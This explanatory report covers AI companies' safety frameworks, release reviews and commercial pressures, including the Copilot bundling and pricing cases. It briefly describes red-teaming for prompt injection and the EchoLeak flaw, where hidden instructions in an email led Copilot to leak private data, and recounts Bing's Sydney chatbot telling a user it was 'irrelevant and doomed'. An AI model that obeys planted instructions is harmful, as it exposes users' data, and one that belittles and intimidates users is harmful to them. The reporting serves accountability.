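# Commercial pressure and responsible-AI commitments at large technology companies

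## What have the companies promised, and who decides when a product ships?

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer questions or carry out tasks for a user. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations, and its developer then trains it to follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT made assistants popular after its release in November 2022. Microsoft (Copilot), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Meta AI) followed within about a year, and Apple and Amazon have since been rebuilding Siri and Alexa around language models. Most people encounter assistants in products they already use, such as search engines, word processors, phones and messaging apps.

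AI assistants sometimes invent facts or leak personal details, and the most capable models could also help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Companies call their efforts to prevent such harms "responsible AI", and the large ones have all made public promises about it while competing to release products. A promise can slow a launch only if it is specific enough to apply to the product and someone inside the company has the authority to insist on it.

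### Four kinds of promise

The oldest promises are statements of principle. Google published its AI principles in June 2018. They set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons. Microsoft's six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Such statements constrain the companies very little. A product manager cannot tell from the word "fairness" whether a chatbot is ready, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the company had broken its word. Google's list of excluded applications was the easiest part for an outsider to check, but Google removed it in February 2025.

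Internal standards turn principles into tasks. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, whose second version the company published in June 2022, lists numbered goals with requirements under each. Goal A1 requires teams to complete an impact assessment, and Goal T2 covers what they must tell customers about a system's abilities and limits. Such a standard binds employees like any other company policy, but the company can revise it or grant exceptions, and customers have no direct way to enforce it.

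Frontier safety frameworks, which cover the most capable models of the day, are narrower and set conditional rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It defines a High and a Critical level for each. A model that can automate a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target, for instance, reaches High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI may not release it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

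These rules are much more specific than principles, but they cover only extreme outcomes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An assistant that gives bad medical advice or upsets a teenager falls far below that threshold, and OpenAI handles such cases under other policies. In the 2025 version, it also moved persuasion out of the framework, saying the risk did not fit the definition. A company could therefore comply fully with its frontier framework and still ship an assistant that does a lot of everyday harm.

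Companies have also made commitments to governments. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on matters such as security testing before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks and to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. Neither text carries a legal penalty of its own, and the wording leaves companies some discretion. In its own list of commitments from July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm) that would include tests for dangerous capabilities. It also promised to share summaries of the results with "key stakeholders" in a manner appropriate to safety and security, but Microsoft would decide what was appropriate.

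Voluntary commitments have started to overlap with legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It counts a risk as serious if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than in the company's older Preparedness Framework. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk, but OpenAI still makes that assessment itself. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks and the new document as an application of it to specific legal duties.

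The main promises, in order of date:

- June 2018: Google publishes its AI principles.
- June 2022: Microsoft publishes version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard.
- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary commitments at the White House. Apple joins a year later.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the frontier safety frameworks.
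- December 2023: OpenAI (2023) adopts the first version of its Preparedness Framework and with it creates a Safety Advisory Group.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, sign the Seoul commitments.
- April 2025: OpenAI issues version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.
- May 2026: OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework.

### One product through a release review

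A release review is the set of internal checks that a product must pass before launch. The fullest public description from a large company is probably *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), which the company wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn. Its worked example is Bing Chat, the search assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023 and later renamed Copilot. Microsoft was describing its own process to governments some months after the launch, so the account is best read as a description of how the review was designed, not of how well it worked under pressure.

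Microsoft's process starts with an impact assessment, in which the product team describes what the system is for, whom it could harm and how someone might misuse it. Staff with responsible-AI duties inside each product group help, along with a vice president accountable for the work and a central Office of Responsible AI. An unfinished assessment or an unaddressed risk could presumably delay the team. However, Microsoft gave these people the job of measuring and improving practice, and did not describe any power to stop a product on their own authority.

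The next step is red-teaming. Microsoft has had a dedicated AI Red Team since 2018. Its testers check whether instructions hidden in a web page or document can hijack the assistant (prompt injection), and whether it produces harmful content or leaks personal information. They repeat each attempt many times, because a language model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. For Bing Chat, experts first worked with OpenAI to test the underlying model, then ran many rounds of tests on the finished application. A separate group used the application as ordinary people would, to find problems that arise without an attacker.

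Testing of this kind shows which failures are possible. Microsoft also built automated measurements of how common they are, including one for "groundedness", the share of an answer that the assistant's source material supports. The team then added content filters, links to sources and a cap on the number of exchanges in one conversation. It added the cap only after the public preview had begun.

A bad result from the red team can delay a launch if the people in charge choose to wait for a fix. The testers have no vote in that decision, at least in Microsoft's description. Testing was also only partly independent in 2023. Microsoft wrote that it was "implementing processes" to have its AI Red Team, which is separate from the product groups, test every high-risk generative product. It was also still building the capacity to bring in outside experts, three months after promising to do so at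 the White House.

Sign-off happened at two levels. A joint board with OpenAI reviewed the model, and Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the product because a model can behave differently once filters and instructions are added. Hard questions went to a Responsible AI Council chaired by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, which Microsoft said was meant to convene leadership "to make tough calls". A reviewer who objects can therefore get a hearing from people with the power to delay a launch. But Scott was also executive vice president of AI, so one of the two people chairing the final internal check had a direct interest in AI products reaching the market. Microsoft mentioned no rule that would make a reviewer's objection binding on the council or the chief executive, so senior leaders could have launched a product against a review body's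 advice without breaking any procedure the company described.

The next step is a staged rollout. Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group first so that it could fix problems before a broader release. Each expansion of access is a new release decision, and the managers who run the product can pause the rollout at each one. The drawback is that a company can launch with less certainty, because early users do part of the testing.

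After launch, the work turns to monitoring. Red-teamers from different regions kept attacking Bing Chat, and Microsoft updated its measurements each time the product changed. In October 2023 it began paying outsiders up to $15,000 for each report of a flaw in its AI products, starting with Bing. Its bounties for flaws in some other software went up to $250,000. Launch also shifts the burden of proof. Before launch, an unresolved objection is at least a reason to consider waiting, but afterwards the assistant stays up unless someone with authority decides to restrict it or take it down in view of customers and competitors.

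### The Deployment Safety Board

The joint Deployment Safety Board is a rare case of two companies agreeing to review models together. Microsoft and OpenAI set up its processes in 2021, before the White House commitments and before any law required such a review. The companies defined capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before Microsoft put it into a product. Teams from both companies prepared files for the board on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The files included results from adversarial tests and, where appropriate, from outside evaluators. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

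On paper, the joint board is a stronger check than a single company's committee, because each partner could see the other's evidence and an executive at one firm could not easily silence the other's staff. But both partners gained from a release, since OpenAI wanted its model in Microsoft's products and Microsoft wanted to sell them. Microsoft's account left out who sat on the board, how it voted and what would happen if it refused approval. These details matter because in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval.

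It is unclear whether the board Microsoft shared with OpenAI still reviews anything in 2026. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that keeps Microsoft as its primary cloud partner but gives both companies more freedom to pursue other opportunities. Microsoft now also trains its own models and offers Anthropic's models in Copilot, and the board was not designed to cover those models. The Responsible AI Standard and Microsoft's own product review do not depend on the partnership in the same way, so they are the more durable part of what the company described in 2023. Microsoft also published a frontier framework in February 2025.

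### Who has the last word

OpenAI states who decides more plainly than most companies do. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews each model covered by the Preparedness Framework. The group receives a Capabilities Report with the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and under the framework the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

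There is a reasonable case for this. An advisory committee that could block a decision by not finishing its work would be poorly designed, particularly when a new danger calls for a quick response, and somebody has to be accountable for the outcome. The problem is that the group has little independence to begin with. Leadership appoints its members and chair, members serve one-year terms, and the framework asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, let employees request a summary, and publish its reasons for major deployments. But it does not promise to tell the public when leadership has overruled the group, so leadership could do so within the rules without the public knowing.

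The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board of directors sits above the company's leadership and can review a decision and, where necessary, have the board reverse it. The extent of that power is somewhat uncertain. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's change of corporate structure, wrote in September that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the right to halt a model's release. The group also noted that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. If the right of approval works as described, it is the most serious check at any of these companies. Approval in advance would be a much stronger check than reversal, since a company cannot fully undo the effects of a model that millions of people have already used.

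Events in 2026 strained this structure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. The new monitoring OpenAI had introduced added about 20 percent in computing overhead, taking up capacity that its products could also use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from the same month, describes the background, which included a security incident involving Hugging Face (a site that hosts AI models) and early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

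On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but it was still revising the rules in August, when it already had a likely candidate.

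The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute matters for the Safety Advisory Group because the group bases its decisions on reports and so depends on the people who run the tests.

OpenAI has begun to argue for checks well before launch. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, it proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Earlier checks also make some commercial sense, because a refusal is most expensive when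 an advisory group receives a finished model that the company has already paid for.

For the other companies, much of the comparison has to rest on outsiders' readings of their documents. The most useful is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts reviewed nine developers. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and it stopped collecting evidence for the index on 3 June. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group.

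At Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, the institute found it unclear which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. It recommended a clear line of authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Google DeepMind had recently extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) and use inside the company. The unclear authority at Google DeepMind seems worse than OpenAI's position in one respect, because OpenAI's critics can point to a specific sentence and ask the company to delete it.

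Meta has published a framework too, and the institute credited it with more detail on how the company identifies risks. The institute recommended that Meta set measurable thresholds, create a way to audit compliance and strengthen protection for whistleblowers. None of these would give a safety body a veto, though stronger whistleblower protection would make it easier to learn about an override. The institute found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, which makes its thresholds closer to principles than rules.

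The February 2025 version of Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* leaves the decision on a model that crosses a danger threshold to senior leadership, much as OpenAI's does. Apple joined the White House commitments but did not sign the ones made at Seoul, and little is public about who at Apple approves an assistant's release or could hold it back. The institute did not rate Amazon, Apple or Microsoft, so its comparison leaves out three of the five large companies that put assistants into products people already own.

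## Why do companies put assistants into existing products so quickly?

A company that already has software on someone's phone or office computer can add an assistant with an update, while a newcomer has to persuade that person to find, install and perhaps pay for something new. Large companies can use this advantage immediately, but it may shrink if people get used to opening a rival's assistant first. This is easiest to see at Microsoft, because it tells investors about Copilot sales and has had to defend in court how it sells Copilot.

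### The installed base and the default setting

Microsoft's business software has over 15 million commercial users in the UK alone, according to the CMA, Britain's competition and consumer regulator. These customers have already signed a contract and approved the supplier. Many also keep their emails and documents on Microsoft's servers, where Copilot can read them. A rival usually needs a new contract, a new security review and permission to access the same files.

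Microsoft can therefore make very large sales in a short time. In July, Microsoft (2026) told investors that NHS England was rolling out Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and that the accounting firm EY had given 400,000 employees a new package that includes it. Businesses were paying for over 30 million Copilot seats, each a licence for one employee. That was roughly one in fifteen of the more than 450 million paid business seats Microsoft had reported in January for Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. Daily users rose by nearly 50 percent in the following quarter, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), though Microsoft gave no new total.

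The best evidence of the power of defaults comes from search engines. In August 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and found that it had paid more than $26 billion in 2021 for default placement in browsers and on phones. Bing handled about 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, far above its share elsewhere. Some of that gap must come from self-selection, since people who dislike Microsoft's products tend to install another browser. Still, Google is unlikely to have paid so much for a setting that anyone can change in a minute unless most people left it alone.

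The Federal Court of Australia (2025) declared that a Google subsidiary had broken competition law in about December 2019. The case concerned understandings under which phone companies pre-installed Google Search as the only search engine on the Android phones they sold.

Defaults can also determine what a customer pays. Since 1 December 2026, usage-based billing has been on by default for the Copilot licences that Microsoft sells to small and midsize businesses. Millward reported a preset limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, which the reseller managing the account can lower to zero. If the reseller overlooks the setting, a business could pay for extra use that nobody there chose to buy.

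The CMA is now examining defaults together with bundling, which means selling an assistant as part of a product that customers already pay for. *Getting down to business*, a briefing from the law firm Macfarlanes, lists Copilot's features among the products in scope, alongside Word, Excel and Teams. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) drew the regulator's attention to Copilot Chat, a basic version of the assistant that comes free with many Microsoft licences. The provider competes with Microsoft and would gain from restrictions, but rivals do have to charge for something that customers otherwise receive at no visible cost.

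In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software. This would allow rules on bundles, compatibility and customer choice (Salvador, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*, 2026). The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

### What bundling does to the price

A company that adds an assistant to an existing subscription and raises the price earns more from every subscriber who stays, including those who never open the assistant. Selling the assistant separately would show the company how many people want it enough to pay for it.

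Under most reasonable assumptions, Microsoft is likely to earn more by adding Copilot to every subscription and raising the price by A$50 a year than by selling it separately, because few people would give up their word processor and stored files over that amount. Suppose 100 people each pay A$109 a year, the old price of Microsoft's Personal plan in Australia. If ten of them bought Copilot as a A$50 extra, revenue would rise from A$10,900 to A$11,400. If Microsoft instead included Copilot in everyone's plan and charged A$159, revenue would reach A$15,900 with no cancellations. At least 29 people would have to cancel before the bundle earned less than the separate product. The ten buyers are an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the cost of running the assistant.

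Microsoft's accounts fit this pattern. In the quarter to June 2026, revenue from consumer Microsoft 365 subscriptions rose 24 percent while the number of subscriptions rose only 7 percent, so revenue per subscription rose by about 16 percent. Microsoft attributed the growth to revenue per user and warned that it would slow as "last year's price increase" dropped out of the comparison. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, for the quarter to September, showed growth of 17 percent. The accounts do not separate the effect of Copilot from currency movements or customers choosing more expensive plans, so we cannot tell from them how much subscribers valued Copilot.

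At first, business customers could mostly choose whether to buy Microsoft's full workplace Copilot, because Microsoft sold it as an extra at a list price of $30 per user per month. That is also changing with the new E7 package, which EY bought. It combines Copilot with security products and a system for managing AI agents (assistants that carry out multi-step tasks). Customers bought millions of E7 seats within two months of its launch. A company that wants the security products may end up with Copilot as well, and the sale counts as evidence of demand for AI.

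### Microsoft 365 in Australia

Microsoft added Copilot to its home subscriptions in Australia, one of the first countries to get it, on 31 October 2024, and began the worldwide rollout in January 2025. Starting in a smaller market let Microsoft learn how customers reacted to both the price and the technology.

Microsoft raised the price of its annual Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 (45 percent) and its Family plan from A$139 to A$179 (29 percent). It announced the change in a blog post and two emails to subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft in the Federal Court. It alleges that these messages misled about 2.7 million customers by suggesting that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

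A third option, the "Classic" plans, kept the existing features at the old price without Copilot. To find them, a subscriber had to open the subscription settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed the Classic plans to keep more people on the more expensive ones. The regulator first learned of the Classic plans largely from consumers who had found them while cancelling.

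The regulator's example is a customer who bought a Personal plan in April 2024. An email on 9 January 2025 told the customer about the new AI features and the new price. A second email, on 13 April, gave the amount and date of the next payment and explained how to cancel. Six days later the plan renewed at A$159. Neither email mentioned that the customer could have stayed at A$109.

The amount at stake is easy to bound:

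- If all 2.7 million customers had the Family plan, the extra A$40 each would come to A$108 million a year.
- If all of them had the Personal plan, the extra A$50 each would come to A$135 million a year.

These figures are an upper limit on one year's extra revenue, not an estimate of harm, because some of the 2.7 million customers wanted Copilot, some cancelled or found the Classic plan, and some later took a refund. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* mentioned a possible refund bill of up to A$175 million. That is more than a full year of the price increase for all affected customers combined, so it presumably covers a longer period or rests on different assumptions.

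Microsoft apologised soon after the ACCC sued, conceding that "we could have been clearer" about the plans without AI, and offered refunds to eligible subscribers who switched to Classic. But it is contesting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), a July analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, describes the defence. Microsoft accepts that neither the blog post nor the emails mentioned Classic, but it calls Classic a "retention offer", a temporary deal for subscribers who were already cancelling, and argues that the cancellation page was the natural place for it. Microsoft also relies on a support article and another blog post, both from January 2025, that did explain the option, and on the links in its emails to pages for managing a subscription.

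Microsoft argues that delivering new features is "the essence of a subscription software model" and denies that Copilot was a separate AI product added to the bundle. This argument matters beyond one price rise, because if an assistant is simply the next update, a company can give it to millions of people without asking them. But Copilot added running costs for Microsoft and came with a price increase of up to 45 percent, so the comparison with a routine update is rather strained.

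Maddocks expects Microsoft's main arguments to face "real headwinds". Australian courts look at the overall impression a message leaves on an ordinary consumer, and a renewal notice that lists a customer's options but omits the cheapest could be a misleading half-truth. The firm thinks Classic being temporary is more likely to affect the remedy than liability. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit obtained, or 30 percent of turnover over the period if the benefit cannot be determined.

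Italy's competition authority also opened an investigation into the same price change on 26 June 2026, as Calatayud reported in *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles* (2026). It suspects that Microsoft failed to make clear that it had added Copilot and Designer, an AI image tool, to the subscription. It also suspects that Microsoft made the increase hard to refuse by moving people to the more expensive plan by default. Microsoft said it would cooperate and was committed to complying with Italian consumer law.

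The British case followed on 27 July. In the UK, a Personal plan with Copilot costs £84.99 a year, compared with £59.99 for Classic (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The CMA's case page, *Microsoft* (2026), states that the regulator has made no finding. The Italian authority has not announced one either.

### Rivals, data centres and usage data

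Being able to charge more for Office explains why Microsoft would want Copilot in it eventually, but doesn't fully explain why Microsoft added it so soon. The hurry comes partly from fear of losing the main product. If people start their working day by asking an assistant to write a report, Word could become one of several formats the assistant can produce, and whoever owns the assistant would decide which software it opens. Google faces the same danger in search, which brings in more than half of its parent company Alphabet's revenue. Microsoft attacked that business when it put a chatbot into Bing in February 2023, though in office software Microsoft itself has the most to lose.

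The timing of launches is consistent with this fear. Google announced on 15 January 2025 that it would include Gemini in its business subscriptions and raise their price, a day before Microsoft changed its home plans worldwide. One day is too short for either company to have reacted to the other, so they probably reached similar plans separately. Two launches in 2026 are a clearer case. Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in January. Microsoft announced its own Copilot Cowork, built with Anthropic's help, in March and made it generally available in June.

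The companies also have to justify what they spend on data centres. Microsoft's capital expenditure was $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026 and $45.2 billion in the next one. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gave Microsoft's forecast as more than $50 billion for the quarter to December and about $170 billion for the whole of 2026. The forecast understates the investment, because capital expenditure excludes operating leases on data centres and Microsoft has just begun to classify more of its leases that way.

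The other large companies are spending on a similar scale. At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors it expected to spend about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Apple spends far less and relies partly on other companies' computing capacity.

About three quarters of Microsoft's spending in the September quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. These chips lose much of their value within a few years, so the revenue to pay for them has to arrive fairly soon. Investors ask about this directly. On the July call, one analyst asked how Microsoft would cope if the industry had built too much, and another asked whether Copilot customers were still running pilots or had moved to broad use. Millward lists the Copilot figures that Microsoft gave in October, which covered daily users, automated tasks, satisfaction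 and large customers. Nobody would expect safety results on an earnings call, but managers know which figures their chief executive will have to report there.

This pressure is easy to overstate in Microsoft's case, because its data centres mostly serve purposes other than Copilot. Thirty million Copilot seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year at the list price, and less after large customers' discounts, which is small beside $170 billion of spending. But Azure, which rents computing to other companies, took in over $100 billion in the year to June, and Microsoft said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft could therefore have rented out the chips it uses to answer free Copilot questions. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, also told analysts that Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors if demand changed.

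The pressure is probably stronger at Meta, which has had no comparable cloud business and has had to earn a return on the money through its own apps and advertising.

Companies also add assistants to existing products to collect usage data, though this incentive is the hardest to measure. Users show the company what they ask for and where the answers fail, and sometimes they rate an answer without meaning to. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, suggests code that the programmer keeps or rejects, and each decision is a small judgement of quality. Microsoft reported in July that one of its own models, MAI-Code-1-Flash, had achieved higher acceptance rates with millions of developers. It said the same model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at much lower cost. A company with this data can send ordinary requests to its own cheaper model and save the expensive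 ones for hard tasks. A rival with better technology but few users would find it much harder to learn where a cheap model is good enough.

Privacy rules and contracts limit how much companies can gain from the data people give their assistants. Microsoft promises business customers that it will not use their documents and prompts to train its foundation models, the general models underlying its products. Consumer products come with fewer restrictions. In December 2025 Meta began, in most countries, using conversations with Meta AI to personalise the content and advertisements it shows people, so each conversation can now earn Meta money elsewhere in its apps.

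The evidence is stronger for some of these incentives than for others. Microsoft's accounts show the gain from bundling, and Google's payments for default placement show the value of defaults. Fear of rivals and the desire for data have to be inferred from the timing of launches and from what executives emphasise.

### Copilot in Windows

Microsoft met the most open resistance over Windows. It had added Copilot buttons to the taskbar and to small programs such as Notepad, and a Copilot key to new keyboards. In November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote on X that Windows was evolving into an "agentic OS", an operating system in which AI agents act for the user. Most of the replies were hostile, and many people said they wanted Microsoft to fix slow menus and faulty updates first. Microsoft had already lost some goodwill in the dispute over Recall, a feature that stores images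 of a user's screen and that the company delayed in 2024 after security objections.

Microsoft pulled back somewhat in 2026. In March, Davuluri said the company would remove unnecessary Copilot entry points, starting with Notepad, Photos, Widgets and the Snipping Tool. Around the same time, Microsoft paused the automatic installation of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on PCs that already had its Office programs. The changes were partly cosmetic, since Notepad's Copilot button was replaced with a "writing tools" menu that kept the AI features.

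Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has answered critics by saying that Microsoft does not force Copilot on users. This is right in the narrow sense that people can ignore the buttons, hide most of them and uninstall the app. But the Australian case concerns people who, according to the ACCC, did not know they were free to refuse. Automatic installation also leaves the work of removing the product to those who do not want it, which may mean a few clicks for one person but a project for an IT department with 10,000 computers.

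Microsoft has given way on Notepad while fighting the Australian case, perhaps partly because of the difference in revenue. A Copilot button in Notepad brings in no money directly, since the PC maker has usually already paid for Windows, whereas Copilot in Microsoft 365 supports a higher price every year. We can't tell from sales figures how much the resistance mattered. Revenue from Windows and devices fell 22 percent in the September 2026 quarter, but 陆 reported that Microsoft attributed the fall to weak demand for PCs, high inventories and a comparison with the previous year, when the end of support for Windows 10 had lifted sales.

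### How the other four distribute their assistants

Google perhaps has the widest reach. It places AI-written answers above ordinary search results, where users cannot turn them off completely, and it has been replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on Android phones. In February 2026, Alphabet reported more than 750 million monthly users for the separate Gemini app. As Microsoft did with its home plans, Google added AI to its business plans and raised the price, though by less. Gemini had been an extra at about $20 per user per month until January 2025, when Google included it in a standard plan and raised that plan's price from $12 to $14.

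Meta offers its basic assistant for free. It put Meta AI into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, often in the search bar, and claimed a billion monthly users by May 2025. WhatsApp users cannot remove the Meta AI button. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into this in July 2025 and later extended it to terms that barred rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service. Because the assistant is free, the dispute is about attention and competitors' access rather than higher prices.

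Amazon bundled Alexa+, the new version of its voice assistant, with its Prime membership. When it announced the service in February 2025, it made it free to Prime members and priced it at $19.99 a month for everyone else. Prime cost $14.99 a month in the United States, so hardly anyone would buy the assistant alone, and its stand-alone price mainly made Prime look like a bargain.

Apple has moved most slowly, although it had 2.5 billion active devices by January 2026. Since early 2025 it has turned on Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, by default on compatible devices. In January 2026 it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini, which also gives Google a way onto its main competitor's phones. Apple has more time than Google because it earns most of its money from devices, so a weak assistant hurts it only if people start to choose phones for the assistant.

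### "Pushed on users" and "unsafe" are separate complaints

Critics often treat two different objections as one. The first is that companies push assistants on people who did not ask for them, or charge them without giving them a clear choice. The second is that the assistants are unsafe. The Australian, Italian and British consumer cases against Microsoft concern only the first. Stanciuc notes that the British investigation is about Microsoft's marketing of the plans, not the technology. If Microsoft loses all three cases, subscribers may get refunds and clearer emails, but those remedies would not reduce Copilot's mistakes.

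Products that people choose to use can also cause harm. A companion chatbot can encourage a vulnerable teenager who signed up for it to do something dangerous, and a clear opt-out would do little for that teenager. Better content filters would do nothing for a pensioner in Melbourne who pays A$50 a year for a feature he never opens.

Wider distribution affects safety because the same failure rate affects more people. If an assistant seriously failed one user in 100,000 each month, it would fail ten people a month with a million users and 10,000 with a billion. People who get an assistant by default have also had less reason to learn its limits than people who sought one out.

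The access that makes a built-in assistant useful also creates a security risk. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot could later follow and pass on private data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. A separate chatbot with no access to the mailbox could not have leaked the same data.

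Established companies have reasons to be careful that start-ups lack. If Copilot leaks a bank's or hospital's records, that customer can drop Microsoft as a supplier, and Microsoft would lose its Office and Azure business too. But this pressure comes mainly from large customers with lawyers and security teams. A home subscriber or WhatsApp user has much less leverage. And once an assistant is part of a product with a new price and a renewal date, the company can't remove it without changing the price, the marketing and the forecast it gave investors.

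## What happened when Microsoft and Google rushed to answer ChatGPT?

Microsoft and Google had both worked on chatbots for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Microsoft was testing one with Bing users in India. Google had shown a model called LaMDA in 2021 but let only small groups try it. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, both companies had opened a chatbot to a wider public, and both had heard from their own testers or staff about the kind of failure that later made the news.

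Microsoft and Google had reasons to be careful. In 2016 Microsoft took down Tay, a Twitter chatbot, less than 24 hours after launch because it was posting racist abuse. On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and textbooks, as a tool for summarising research and writing reference articles. Scientists soon found that it invented sources and wrote confident nonsense. According to Semafor, it produced a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

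ChatGPT came out less than two weeks later. It made things up too, but people loved it. OpenAI had trained it to decline many requests and presented it as a research preview, whereas Meta had promised that Galactica would provide scientific knowledge. OpenAI also had much less of a reputation to lose. Executives who had taken Galactica as a warning now had to weigh that warning against the success of a product that reached an estimated 100 million users by the end of January.

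### Bing Chat before and after its launch

The main events, in order of date:

- Late 2020: Microsoft begins testing a chat feature, codenamed Sydney, in India.
- Summer 2022: OpenAI gives Microsoft access to its next model, later named GPT-4.
- 23 November 2022: A user in India complains on Microsoft's support forum about Sydney's behaviour.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft launches the new Bing as a limited preview. More than a million people join the waiting list within two days.
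- 16 February: The New York Times publishes Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with the chatbot.
- 17 February: Microsoft limits conversations to five exchanges each and 50 a day.
- 21 February: Microsoft raises the limit to six exchanges.
- Mid-March: Microsoft confirms that the new Bing has been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The November complaint came from a user named Deepa Gupta, who wrote that Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sophia. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, wrote that when Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those that American users published three months later.

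A second tester, who said he had access from mid-December to early January, posted similar examples in the same thread as Gupta, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. In one, the chatbot listed the ways it was right and he was wrong, and ended by pointing out that he was human and it was a bot.

Microsoft had this information but apparently did nothing with it. The customer service agent who answered Gupta asked whether the post was about Bing. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote that a year of running Sydney in several markets had produced "literally zero" complaints of this kind. As Semafor noted, he conceded afterwards that a few seemed to have escaped his team. Parakhin may well have accurately described the feedback that reached him, but a staged rollout only works if somebody reads the complaints and passes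 them to the people who decide on the next stage.

Microsoft put the unreleased model into Bing even though OpenAI, too, had warned it about the risks, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

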